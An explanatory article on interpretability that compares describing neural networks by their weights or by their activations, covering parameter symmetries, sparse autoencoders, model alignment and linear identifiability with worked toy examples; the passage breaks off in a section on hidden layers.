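# Describing neural networks by their activations or by their weights

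## What are weights and activations?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. The weights and the architecture, which is how the layers connect, together define the function. Its activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, can start from the weights or from the activations.

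*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory during a run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar description, in which the weights implement an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step until it reaches an output.

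A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It takes one number, x, and has two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an input weight and applies the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The input weights are 1 and 2. The network then multiplies the two results by the output weights, 3 and 1, and adds them up:

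h₁ = ReLU(1 · x)
h₂ = ReLU(2 · x)
output = 3 · h₁ + 1 · h₂

At x = 1, the activations h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 2, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. At x = −1, both products are negative, so both activations and the output are zero. The four weights are the same in both cases.

### Three descriptions of one network

The most external description of a network is its behaviour, the map from inputs to outputs. The two-unit network returns 5x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Anyone who can submit inputs and see the outputs can study behaviour. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that this makes the approach practical for proprietary models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They add that studying behaviour gives little insight into how the model reaches a decision. For example, nobody could distinguish the two-unit network from a network with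 a single hidden unit, input weight 1 and output weight 5, by testing inputs and outputs, because both return the same output for every input.

A description by activations records the activations that particular inputs produce, such as (1, 2) at x = 1 and (0, 0) at x = −1. Making one requires data to run through the network and access to its hidden layers. Across a few more inputs, the second activation is always twice the first, and both are zero when x is negative. The description doesn't show how the network uses these activations. At x = 1, the second unit has the larger activation but contributes only 2 to the output, while the first contributes 3, because their output weights differ. The description also covers only the inputs that were run. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, an article on visualising image models, compares studying one input's activations to inspecting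 single trees when one wants a map of the forest. Covering more inputs requires a large dataset, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives the photograph collection ImageNet as a typical example.

The weights of the two-unit network are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 1. Reading them requires access to the network's internals but no data. Together with the architecture, they determine the output for every possible input, so a reader can calculate every activation and output mentioned so far. The weights don't show what x stands for, which might be a temperature or the brightness of a pixel, or which values of x the network receives in use. In a large network, it is also hard to see what a given weight contributes without running the computation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model receives another network's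 weights as text and cannot run that network. The paper compares this task to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

A network's weights determine its activations on any given input, as well as its behaviour. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, however. For example, one can reorder or rescale hidden units without changing any output.

### The parts of a transformer

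Most of the networks in the later sections are language models with the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses a table of weights called the embedding to turn each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe everything that follows as additions to that vector. They call the running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in, usually in two steps:

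x ← x + (the sum of the outputs of the attention heads)
x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, another matrix of weights (the unembedding) converts the vector at each position into a score for every token that might come next.

Attention heads move information from one token's residual stream to another's. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", for instance, a model needs information about the plural "keys" at the position of "cabinet". The output of one head at token i is

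W_O W_V (A_i1 x₁ + A_i2 x₂ + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the vectors of the tokens up to and including token i. The number A_i1 is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to token 1, and the shares add up to one. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head picks up and what it writes at the destination. They are weights and stay the same for every text. The attention shares are activations, which the head computes afresh for each text with two more weight matrices, W_Q and W_K.

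A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token separately. It has the same form as the two-unit network, but with thousands of hidden units, called neurons, and vectors in place of single numbers. Apart from constant terms, the layer computes W_out ReLU(W_in x), though many models use a smoother function than ReLU.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer so that they could split its weights into parts. The model is tiny by current standards, with about 67 million weights, while its residual stream holds 768 numbers per token at any layer. About 28 million of the weights are in the attention and MLP layers, and the rest are in the embedding, which has 768 numbers for each of 50,277 vocabulary entries. A single MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, each with 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, for a total of about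 4.7 million weights.

The weights contain roughly 87,000 times as many numbers as the residual stream at one layer for a single token. After about 87,000 tokens of text, a record of the residual stream at that layer is longer than the complete list of weights, and it keeps growing as more text is supplied. For Olah, the main attraction of weights is that they are a finite description of what the network does on all possible inputs, of which there are far too many to explore.

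### Why interpretability began with activations

Even so, researchers spent little time on the weights at first. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found this surprising in *Visualizing Weights*. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping which neurons connect to which, and would also value knowing how strong the connections are, while researchers on artificial networks already have those strengths. Yet as far as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues knew, nobody before their project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. People did publish pictures of the first-layer weights of image models, which make sense as images because they connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels.

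Weights deeper in the network are harder to interpret. Each one connects two units, and its value means nothing unless one knows what both units respond to. Two units may also influence each other through several layers in between, and then no single weight records the connection. There are also a great many weights, including a long tail of small ones whose importance Voss and colleagues could not judge.

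Activations are easier to interpret than weights. A researcher can run thousands of images through a network, pick out the ones that most activate a certain neuron, and notice that they all contain curves. Olah argues that one has to work out what the activations represent before one can understand the weights between them at all, just as the line of code y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. *Paper Summary* (2026), by the interpretability research company Goodfire, attributes the field's focus on activations to the difficulty of reading large matrices of weights, and argues that the computations themselves still need explaining.

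### Features and the tools for finding them

Researchers hope to find features in activations. A feature is a property of the input that a pattern of activations encodes, such as "this text is in French". The exact definition is unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They tentatively favour the last.

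There is more agreement on how to model a feature, which is as a direction in the space of activations. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the model as

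h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where h is the activation vector, each w is the direction of a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. In the two-unit network the activations at any positive x are x times (1, 2). The feature "how far the input lies above zero" therefore has the direction (1, 2).

A feature's direction sometimes coincides with a single neuron, but often it does not. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, so if a layer encodes more than n features, some of them must overlap. However, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

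Elhage and colleagues' toy models had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

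Shi and colleagues represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, for example at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 2. The activation vector is then (2, 0), and measuring it along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. The negative numbers are interference from the overlap. ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore causes more errors the more often features occur together.

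A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property from the activations. The linear kind computes

prediction = v · h + c

where the researcher fits the vector v and the constant c to labelled examples, say passages marked as French or not French. In the two-unit network a probe with v = (0.2, 0.4) and c = 0 recovers the strength of the feature above: at x = 1 it gives 0.2 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.

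With a probe, the researcher has to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the directions in the dictionary, and each entry of z is the amount of the matching direction to use. Training adjusts U, D, b and c so that the reconstruction ĥ stays close to h while most entries of z are zero. The three-feature example contains a small SAE. It turns the vector (2, 0) into z = (2, 0, 0), and twice the first direction gives (2, 0) back. Real dictionaries are much larger. Shi and colleagues mention one with 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

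A transcoder has almost the same form, but it imitates a layer's computation, where an SAE reconstructs one set of activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

and train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (the sum of the hidden activations)

Here x is the input to an MLP layer, and the constant λ sets how strongly training favours few active units. In the two-unit network at x = 1, an SAE on the hidden layer receives (1, 2) and has to return (1, 2), while a transcoder for the whole network receives 1 and has to return 5.

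Researchers usually give a transcoder far more hidden units than the layer it imitates, hoping that each will represent something recognisable. Dunefsky and colleagues examined one such unit in a transcoder for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They multiplied the unit's input weights by the model's token embeddings to calculate how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate it. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are fragments of Polish and other European surnames.

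## When do different weights compute the same function?

Two sets of weights are functionally equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. The two-unit network, with input weights (1, 2) and output weights (3, 1), has infinitely many equivalents. Swapping its hidden units gives one of them, with input weights (2, 1) and output weights (1, 3):

output = 1 · ReLU(2x) + 3 · ReLU(1x)

The two terms have swapped places, which doesn't change their sum. The activations have swapped too, from (1, 2) to (2, 1) at x = 1.

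Rescaling a unit's weights can also leave the function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) equals α · ReLU(z) for any positive number α. For example, halving the second unit's input weight and doubling its output weight gives input weights (1, 1) and output weights (3, 2). At x = 1 the activations are now (1, 1), but the units still contribute 3 and 2 to the output. The factor has to be positive because a negative factor would flip the sign of the input weight, making the unit active for negative x instead.

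Swaps and rescalings are parameter symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines these as changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input, whatever the starting weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts n independent scaling factors and n! orderings for a hidden layer of n ReLU neurons. For one MLP layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, the number of orderings has more than 9,000 digits.

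If the input weights stay at (1, 1) and the output weights change from (3, 2) to (4, 1), the output is still 5x for positive x and zero otherwise, and the activations are the same on every input. No combination of swaps and rescalings turns one network into the other. Rescaling a unit preserves the product of its input weight and its output weight, and a swap only reorders the products, which are 3 and 2 in one network and 4 and 1 in the other. The change preserves the output because both units compute ReLU(x), so only the sum of their output weights matters. If the units computed different functions, the same change would alter the output.

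If the input weights a and b are positive and the output weights are c and d, the network returns (ac + bd)x for positive x, so it computes the same function exactly when ac + bd = 5. This equation leaves three degrees of freedom among the four weights. Two come from rescaling each unit, and the third comes from transferring output weight between the units.

In *GENNI*, Lengyel, Highnam and colleagues (2020) plotted equivalent weights for this architecture. They started from random weights, trained each set to reproduce a target network's outputs, and mapped the error on planes and three-dimensional slices through the solutions. The low-error regions followed the 1/α curve that rescaling predicts. They appeared in two similar copies, which the researchers attributed to swapping. One slice also had a hole that neither symmetry obviously explains.

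### When the function fixes the weights

The freedom shrinks a great deal if the network has no redundant units and uses a different activation function. Mathematicians worked this out in the 1990s for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, set out the result for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A network of this kind is irreducible if it meets two conditions:

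- Every hidden unit has a non-zero output weight and at least one non-zero input weight.
- No two hidden units have identical or exactly opposite input weights and biases. (A bias is a constant that a unit adds before it applies tanh.)

Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network is irreducible exactly when no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. An irreducible network's only equivalents of the same size come from reordering its hidden units and flipping their signs. A sign flip multiplies a unit's input weights, bias and output weight by −1, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). An irreducible network with n hidden units therefore has 2ⁿ · n! equivalents of the same size.

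With tanh units, the tiny network's weights give the function 3 · tanh(x) + 1 · tanh(2x). The network is irreducible because its input weights, 1 and 2, are neither equal nor opposite, so only eight sets of weights for two hidden units compute this function (two orderings times four choices of sign). With ReLU units, the same four weights belong to a continuous three-dimensional family whose members all compute the same function, because ReLU(2x) is twice ReLU(x), whereas no multiple of tanh(x) equals tanh(2x).

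Albertini and Sontag extended the uniqueness result in 1993. According to Zhao and colleagues, the extension covers activation functions that pass through the origin with a non-zero slope and no curvature there. In 1994, Fefferman found conditions under which a deep tanh network's function determines its architecture and weights, up to the standard symmetries.

It is harder to determine when different weights compute the same function in ReLU networks. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020) proved in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* that, with one hidden layer, only degenerate networks have equivalents beyond those produced by reordering and rescaling neurons. In a degenerate network, two neurons switch on at the same boundary. The tiny network is an example, because both of its neurons switch at x = 0.

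Further equivalences appear in deeper networks. Consider these two:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))
ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both networks return 0 for x below 0, x itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for x above 1. The first has two hidden layers and the second has one. Symmetries that act on one hidden layer at a time never change the number of layers, so they cannot turn one network into the other. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that single-layer symmetries do not account for every equivalence. A simpler case is a unit that never switches on. ReLU(0 · x + 0) and ReLU(0 · x − 1) both return zero for every x, but no rescaling turns the weights of one into those of the other.

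The positive results for deep ReLU networks depend on the architecture. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, reordering and rescaling are the only weight transformations that always preserve the function. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that when no layer is narrower than the input, some settings of the weights have no equivalents beyond those produced by reordering and rescaling. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) requires only that the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two.

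Such theorems guarantee that some networks have uniquely determined weights, but not that a given trained network does. Grigsby and colleagues also estimated how common hidden symmetries are in randomly initialised networks. The probability of having none fell towards zero as they added layers, and rose towards one as they made the layers and the input wider. Modern networks are both deep and wide, so the two trends have opposing effects on them, and training may also change the probability.

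The theorems also assume that we know the function on a whole region of inputs, but in practice we have only a finite list of outputs. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) derives conditions that a computer can check to tell whether a given sample rules out all nearby weights other than rescalings. The paper notes that this matters to companies that want to keep their weights secret. Someone who can choose the queries can already approximately recover a deep ReLU network's weights, up to reordering and rescaling, with an existing algorithm.

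Even more sets of weights are equivalent if they only have to give the same outputs on real data. If two pixels always have the same brightness, a unit with weights 1 and 3 on them gives the same output as a unit with weights 2 and 2, and the two units differ only on images that never occur. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) showed that networks can have large families of approximate equivalents of this sort even when their designers have removed the exact symmetries.

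### Symmetries of a transformer

Reordering the neurons in a transformer's MLP layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the layer computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the only symmetry when the layer uses GELU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights would change the function, because GELU(2z) is not twice GELU(z). The heads of an attention layer can also be reordered, because the layer adds up their outputs.

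There is much more freedom inside a head. Its attention shares depend on a score for each pair of tokens i and j, which is the dot product of two vectors, the query and the key:

score = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

Suppose one doubles the first coordinate of every query and halves the first coordinate of every key. The product of those coordinates stays the same, and so does the score. More generally, one can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse of M's transpose, and the two cancel:

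(M W_Q x_i)ᵀ (M⁻ᵀ W_K x_j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j)

The value and output matrices allow a similar change. Replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged for any invertible N.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a 2025 theorem that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only symmetries of a plain attention layer. The theorem requires that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. Almost all weights meet both conditions. In ViT-Base, an image transformer, each head has four 768 × 64 matrices, or 196,608 weights without biases. M and N are 64 × 64 matrices, with 8,192 free numbers between them, so about 4 per cent of the directions in which one can change a head's weights have no effect on its function.

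Position encodings can reduce this freedom. Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need some way to mark where each token stands. The original transformer adds a fixed vector for each position to the input. This leaves the head's internal calculation alone, and all of its symmetries survive. Many recent language models use rotary encodings instead. These group the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes

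score = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ R (W_K x_j)

where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens.

The matrix R now stands between the two factors that used to cancel. Take a query (q₁, q₂), a key (k₁, k₂) and a distance at which R is a quarter turn. The rotated key is (−k₂, k₁), and the score is −q₁k₂ + q₂k₁. Doubling q₁ and halving k₁ changes the score to −2q₁k₂ + ½q₂k₁. M cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance. Tran and colleagues proved that the only matrices that do this are those that rotate and uniformly scale each pair of coordinates. Each pair contributes two free numbers, so a head with 64 coordinates has 64 free numbers in its query-key part, down from 4,096. The value-output part keeps all its freedom because no rotation comes between its matrices.

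The last symmetry affects the whole model at once. Rotating the residual stream leaves the model's function unchanged if every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it applies the inverse. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes the conditions. A transformer normalises the stream's vector before each layer reads it, often with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so rotating the vector before or after normalisation gives the same result. Stretching a single coordinate does change it, so the symmetry covers rotations and reflections (plus one overall scale) but not all invertible matrices.

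Most models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks the rotational symmetry. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix restores it. LayerNorm, another common normalisation method, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so one must also fold that subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream. Both conversions leave the model's function unchanged. For a residual stream of 768 numbers, the rotations have 294,528 free parameters.

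As far as Tran and colleagues know, nobody has proved for deep transformers in general that the symmetries of the separate parts account for all the symmetries of the whole model.

### Aligning and averaging trained networks

Two networks that start from different random weights rarely end up exactly equivalent. They might still be nearly equivalent under the right symmetry, and researchers test this by averaging their weights. The original tiny network and its swapped version both compute 5x for positive x. Averaging them gives input weights (1.5, 1.5) and output weights (2, 2), and this network computes 6x. Undoing the swap before averaging gives the original network.

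With trained networks A and B, one first looks for a symmetry π that brings B into line with A without changing B's function. One then mixes the weights in varying proportions, λA + (1 − λ)π(B), and measures the loss of each mixture on test data. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. The barrier is the largest excess over the losses of the two originals:

barrier = max over λ of [L(mixture) − (λL(A) + (1 − λ)L(B))]

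If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. This is weaker than functional equivalence, because a low barrier means only that the mixtures perform about as well as the originals on average. A and B may still disagree on individual inputs.

Weight matching finds π by choosing the symmetry that makes the two sets of weights most similar, and needs no data. Activation matching finds it by comparing the networks' activations on the same inputs. Learned matching usually starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of the mixtures, so it needs data too.

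For small MLPs and some convolutional image networks, reordering neurons is enough to connect separately trained models. Theus and colleagues found that it is not enough for transformers. They trained six-layer image transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and six-layer GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. When they restricted learned matching to reorderings, barriers of 0.45 for the image models and 1.58 for the language models remained. Also allowing rotations of the residual stream reduced these to 0.00 and 0.41.

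Li and Shen applied a similar method to much larger public models, and adjusted both networks, whereas earlier work had adjusted only one. Each of their Pythia pairs consists of two models of the same size from the research group EleutherAI, one trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a version of it without duplicates. They tested the language models on Wikipedia text and the image models on ImageNet.

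| Pair of models | Source | No alignment | Weight matching | Best learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer image transformers, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2-style models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
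| Pythia, 1 billion | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Li and Shen | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | Li and Shen | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

For the language models, these barriers are easier to interpret as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (lower is better). The two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models have perplexities of about 13. Their equal mixture has a perplexity of 558 without alignment and 15.7 with it. For OLMo, the aligned mixture has a perplexity of 51.8, compared with roughly 11 for the original models, so size alone does not determine whether alignment works. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training also matter.

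Weight matching, which aligns models by comparing only their weights, worked well on the small models but barely helped the large pretrained ones, and in some cases made the barrier slightly worse. The researchers got good results for the large models only after running data through them and optimising the mixtures directly.

That optimisation also makes the low barriers harder to interpret. Li and Shen trained their alignments on text from the same Wikipedia collection they used for testing. Mixing two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models in a ratio of one to nine gave a perplexity of 9.7, better than either original. The symmetries cannot improve an original model, since they preserve its function exactly, but choosing them to suit the mixtures can adapt the mixtures to this kind of text. On other tasks the mixtures were far worse than the originals. The billion-parameter Pythia model answered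 83.9 per cent of questions correctly on SciQ, a science test, and 56.7 per cent on the easier part of ARC, another science test. The aligned mixture scored 64.4 and 37.2 per cent, compared with 35.5 and 29.1 per cent without alignment. The alignment clearly recovers something the two models share, but it doesn't show that they are the same model in different coordinates.

In a more controlled experiment, Tran and colleagues reset some layers of a trained transformer to random values, retrained only those layers, and repeated this with different random seeds. When they reset just the first attention layer, they could reliably connect the resulting versions, including for 12-layer models on ImageNet and WikiText-103. Their method first matches the order of the heads, then the matrices inside them. In tests on six-layer models, matching the order alone left 62 to 91 per cent of the loss barrier,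 while doing both left about 7 to 12 per cent.

When Tran and colleagues reset the entire model, the method worked only on small datasets. It failed on ImageNet and on three large text collections (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), even after they tried many orderings of the heads and several seeds. This need not contradict Li and Shen's results, because Tran and colleagues chose their alignments without optimising the loss of the mixtures. They caution that a good alignment may exist even if a search fails to find it. The list of symmetries may be incomplete, and there is generally no way to prove that a search has found the best alignment.

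### Comparing and reading individual weights

The distance between two networks' raw weights is a poor guide to how much their functions differ. Changing the tiny network's weights from (1, 2, 3, 1) to (2, 1, 1, 3) changes all four numbers but not the function. Changing only the last weight from 1 to 2 is a smaller change, but it raises the output for positive x from 5x to 7x. For the same reason, the weight in row 17, column 3 of one trained network has no particular relation to the weight in the same place in another.

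One remedy is to align the networks first, with the limits just described. Another is to give each neuron an identity before training. Bürgin and colleagues analysed methods that fix some weights at random values shared by every training run. If the fixed part is large enough, a given neuron tends to learn the same feature each time, and one can average the networks without aligning them. But large fixed weights restrict which features the network can learn. Deleting different connections for different neurons often isn't enough to keep their roles distinct, because a neuron can recover a missing input from others that correlate with it.

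The same problem arises when interpreting the weights of a single network. The size of one weight in a ReLU layer is not very informative by itself, since the tiny network's second unit could have an input weight of 0.002 and an output weight of 1,000 and still contribute 2 at x = 1. The product of the two weights is more informative because rescaling preserves it. In an attention head, single entries of W_Q or W_K depend on an arbitrary choice of M, but the combined matrix W_Qᵀ W_K does not. Theus and colleagues therefore compare heads by their query-key and value-output products. Rotating the residual stream changes even these products, so the residual streams of two models have to be aligned by a rotation before the products can be compared entry by entry.

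How much an individual unit means also depends on where it is in a transformer. An MLP neuron with GELU keeps its identity under the known symmetries, though its position among the neurons can change. A single coordinate of a value vector or of the residual stream does not keep its identity, because an equivalent model can mix it with the other coordinates. This is true of activations as well as weights.

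Redundant units pose a problem that alignment cannot solve. The tiny networks with output weights (3, 2) and (4, 1) have the same behaviour and hidden activations, but deleting the second unit from each leaves the first network computing 3x and the second computing 4x. Before the deletion, this difference is visible only in the output weights.

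## Do networks that behave identically have equivalent activations?

Swapping or rescaling the units of the tiny network changed its activations at x = 1 from (1, 2) to (2, 1) or (1, 1) without changing its behaviour. Those changes are easy to undo. But two networks that behave identically might also come from separate training runs or have different architectures, and then nobody knows in advance how their activations correspond. How much we can infer about the activations from the shared behaviour depends on the layer.

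### The final layer

A language model's last step multiplies a vector of activations by the unembedding, which gives a score for each token. Classifiers end in the same way, with a score for each class. Let W be this last matrix, the readout, and let h(x) be the vector it multiplies on input x. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two networks that give the same scores on every input in some set:

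W′h′(x) = Wh(x)

Both activation vectors have d dimensions. Lee and Kondor prove that if the activations h(x) span all d dimensions, and both readouts have rank d, then there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that

h′(x) = Gh(x) for every x, and W′ = WG⁻¹

The rank condition means that any change in the activations changes at least one score.

The proof first picks d outputs whose rows in W are linearly independent. The matching rows of W′ must be independent too. If some nontrivial combination of them were zero, equal scores would make the same combination of rows in W perpendicular to every h(x). Because the activations span the space, that combination would have to be zero, which contradicts the independence of the rows in W. Stacking the chosen rows gives two invertible square matrices, V and V′, with V′h′(x) = Vh(x). Therefore h′(x) = Gh(x), where G = V′⁻¹V is the same for every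 input. Substituting Gh(x) for h′(x) in the full list of scores gives W′Gh(x) = Wh(x) for every x, so W′G = W because the activations span the space.

Here is an example with two inputs, two dimensions and three outputs, in which G halves the first coordinate:

| | Original network | Equivalent network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on input 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activations on input 2 | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
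| Readout rows | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) |
| Scores on input 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Scores on input 2 | 2, −1, 1 | 2, −1, 1 |
| Cosine between the activations | 0.6 | 0 |

Researchers often judge how similarly a network represents two inputs by the cosine between their activation vectors, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. By this measure, the inputs look fairly similar in one network and unrelated in the other, although the networks give identical scores.

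### Probabilities, biases and the conditions

The result goes back to Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They started from equal probabilities instead of equal scores. Language models and most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The total cancels in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, and the logarithm of that ratio is

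log(p_a / p_b) = (w_a − w_b) · h(x)

where w_a and w_b are the readout rows for outputs a and b. Two networks with the same probabilities agree on all these differences, so the proof works as before with differences of rows in place of the rows themselves. It needs d independent differences, and therefore at least d + 1 outputs. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and they call the conclusion linear identifiability: the network's behaviour determines its final-layer activations up to an invertible linear map.

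Different readouts can give the same probabilities from the same activations, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the output of softmax. In the example, adding (1, 0) to all three rows of the equivalent network's readout raises every score by 1 on both inputs. This doesn't change how the two networks' activations must be related.

If the readout adds a constant, called a bias, to each score, the activations can also shift by a fixed vector b, so that h′(x) = Gh(x) + b. A linear map combined with a shift is called an affine map. For instance, adding (0, 5) to both activation vectors in the original network raises the second and third scores by 5, and biases of −5 on those two scores cancel the change.

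Language models easily have enough outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, for example, has 768 dimensions and 50,277 vocabulary entries. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 final-layer activations cannot meet the condition, because its readout has rank at most 10, which leaves at least 502 directions in which the activations can vary without affecting any score. The tiny two-unit network does not meet it either, because it has only one output and its activations all lie on one line. In a transformer that normalises the residual stream before the unembedding, the theorem applies to the vector after normalisation.

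The theorem assumes exactly equal behaviour, which separate training runs don't produce, so Roeder and colleagues also compared trained models. In one experiment, they trained two word-prediction models with two-dimensional activations on the same text. The two models' activations looked different when plotted but nearly coincided after a linear map. In further experiments, the match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

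### Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

If a linear probe computes v · h in one network, the probe vG⁻¹ gives the same prediction in the other. In the example, the probe (1, 1) gives 3 and 1 on the two inputs, and so does (2, 1) in the equivalent network. Cosines, distances and the values of single coordinates can differ between the two networks. One can convert an SAE in the same way as a probe, but a new SAE trained on the stretched activations might find different directions, because stretching changes which reconstruction errors are large.

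Lee and Kondor asked which other kinds of probe have this stability. They required each family of probes to have a finite number of adjustable coefficients, so that a probe cannot simply learn the task itself. They also required that any affine change of coordinates turn each probe into another in the same family. They proved that the only such families consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes (with a constant) have degree one, and the next family adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

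A probe may need to use products of activations to detect a property that depends on a combination of others. Lee and Kondor encoded two yes/no values in 64-dimensional vectors and used probes to predict whether the values were equal. Linear probes were right 50.1 per cent of the time, which is chance, while quadratic probes, which include products of coordinates, were always right. A quadratic probe restricted to the 50 terms most strongly correlated with its target is not stable under a change of coordinates, because a product of two coordinates generally becomes a sum of many products in the new ones. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates, the full quadratic probe could be rewritten to give the same predictions to within rounding error, while the restricted one did far worse than always guessing the average.

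### Hidden layers

Hidden layers often have more dimensions than the task needs, so the rank conditions can fail. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the consequences for a network with one hidden layer and no activation function:

h = W₁x
output = W₂h

They call this a two-layer linear network, after its two weight matrices. It can compute only linear functions, but many pairs of matrices compute the same one. Suppose the task is to return x₁ from the input (x₁, x₂), using two hidden units. These three networks all do it:

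| Network | Hidden activations | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁, 0) | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| B | (x₁, 10x₂) | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| C | (x₁ + 10x₂, 10x₂) | (1, −1) | x₁ |

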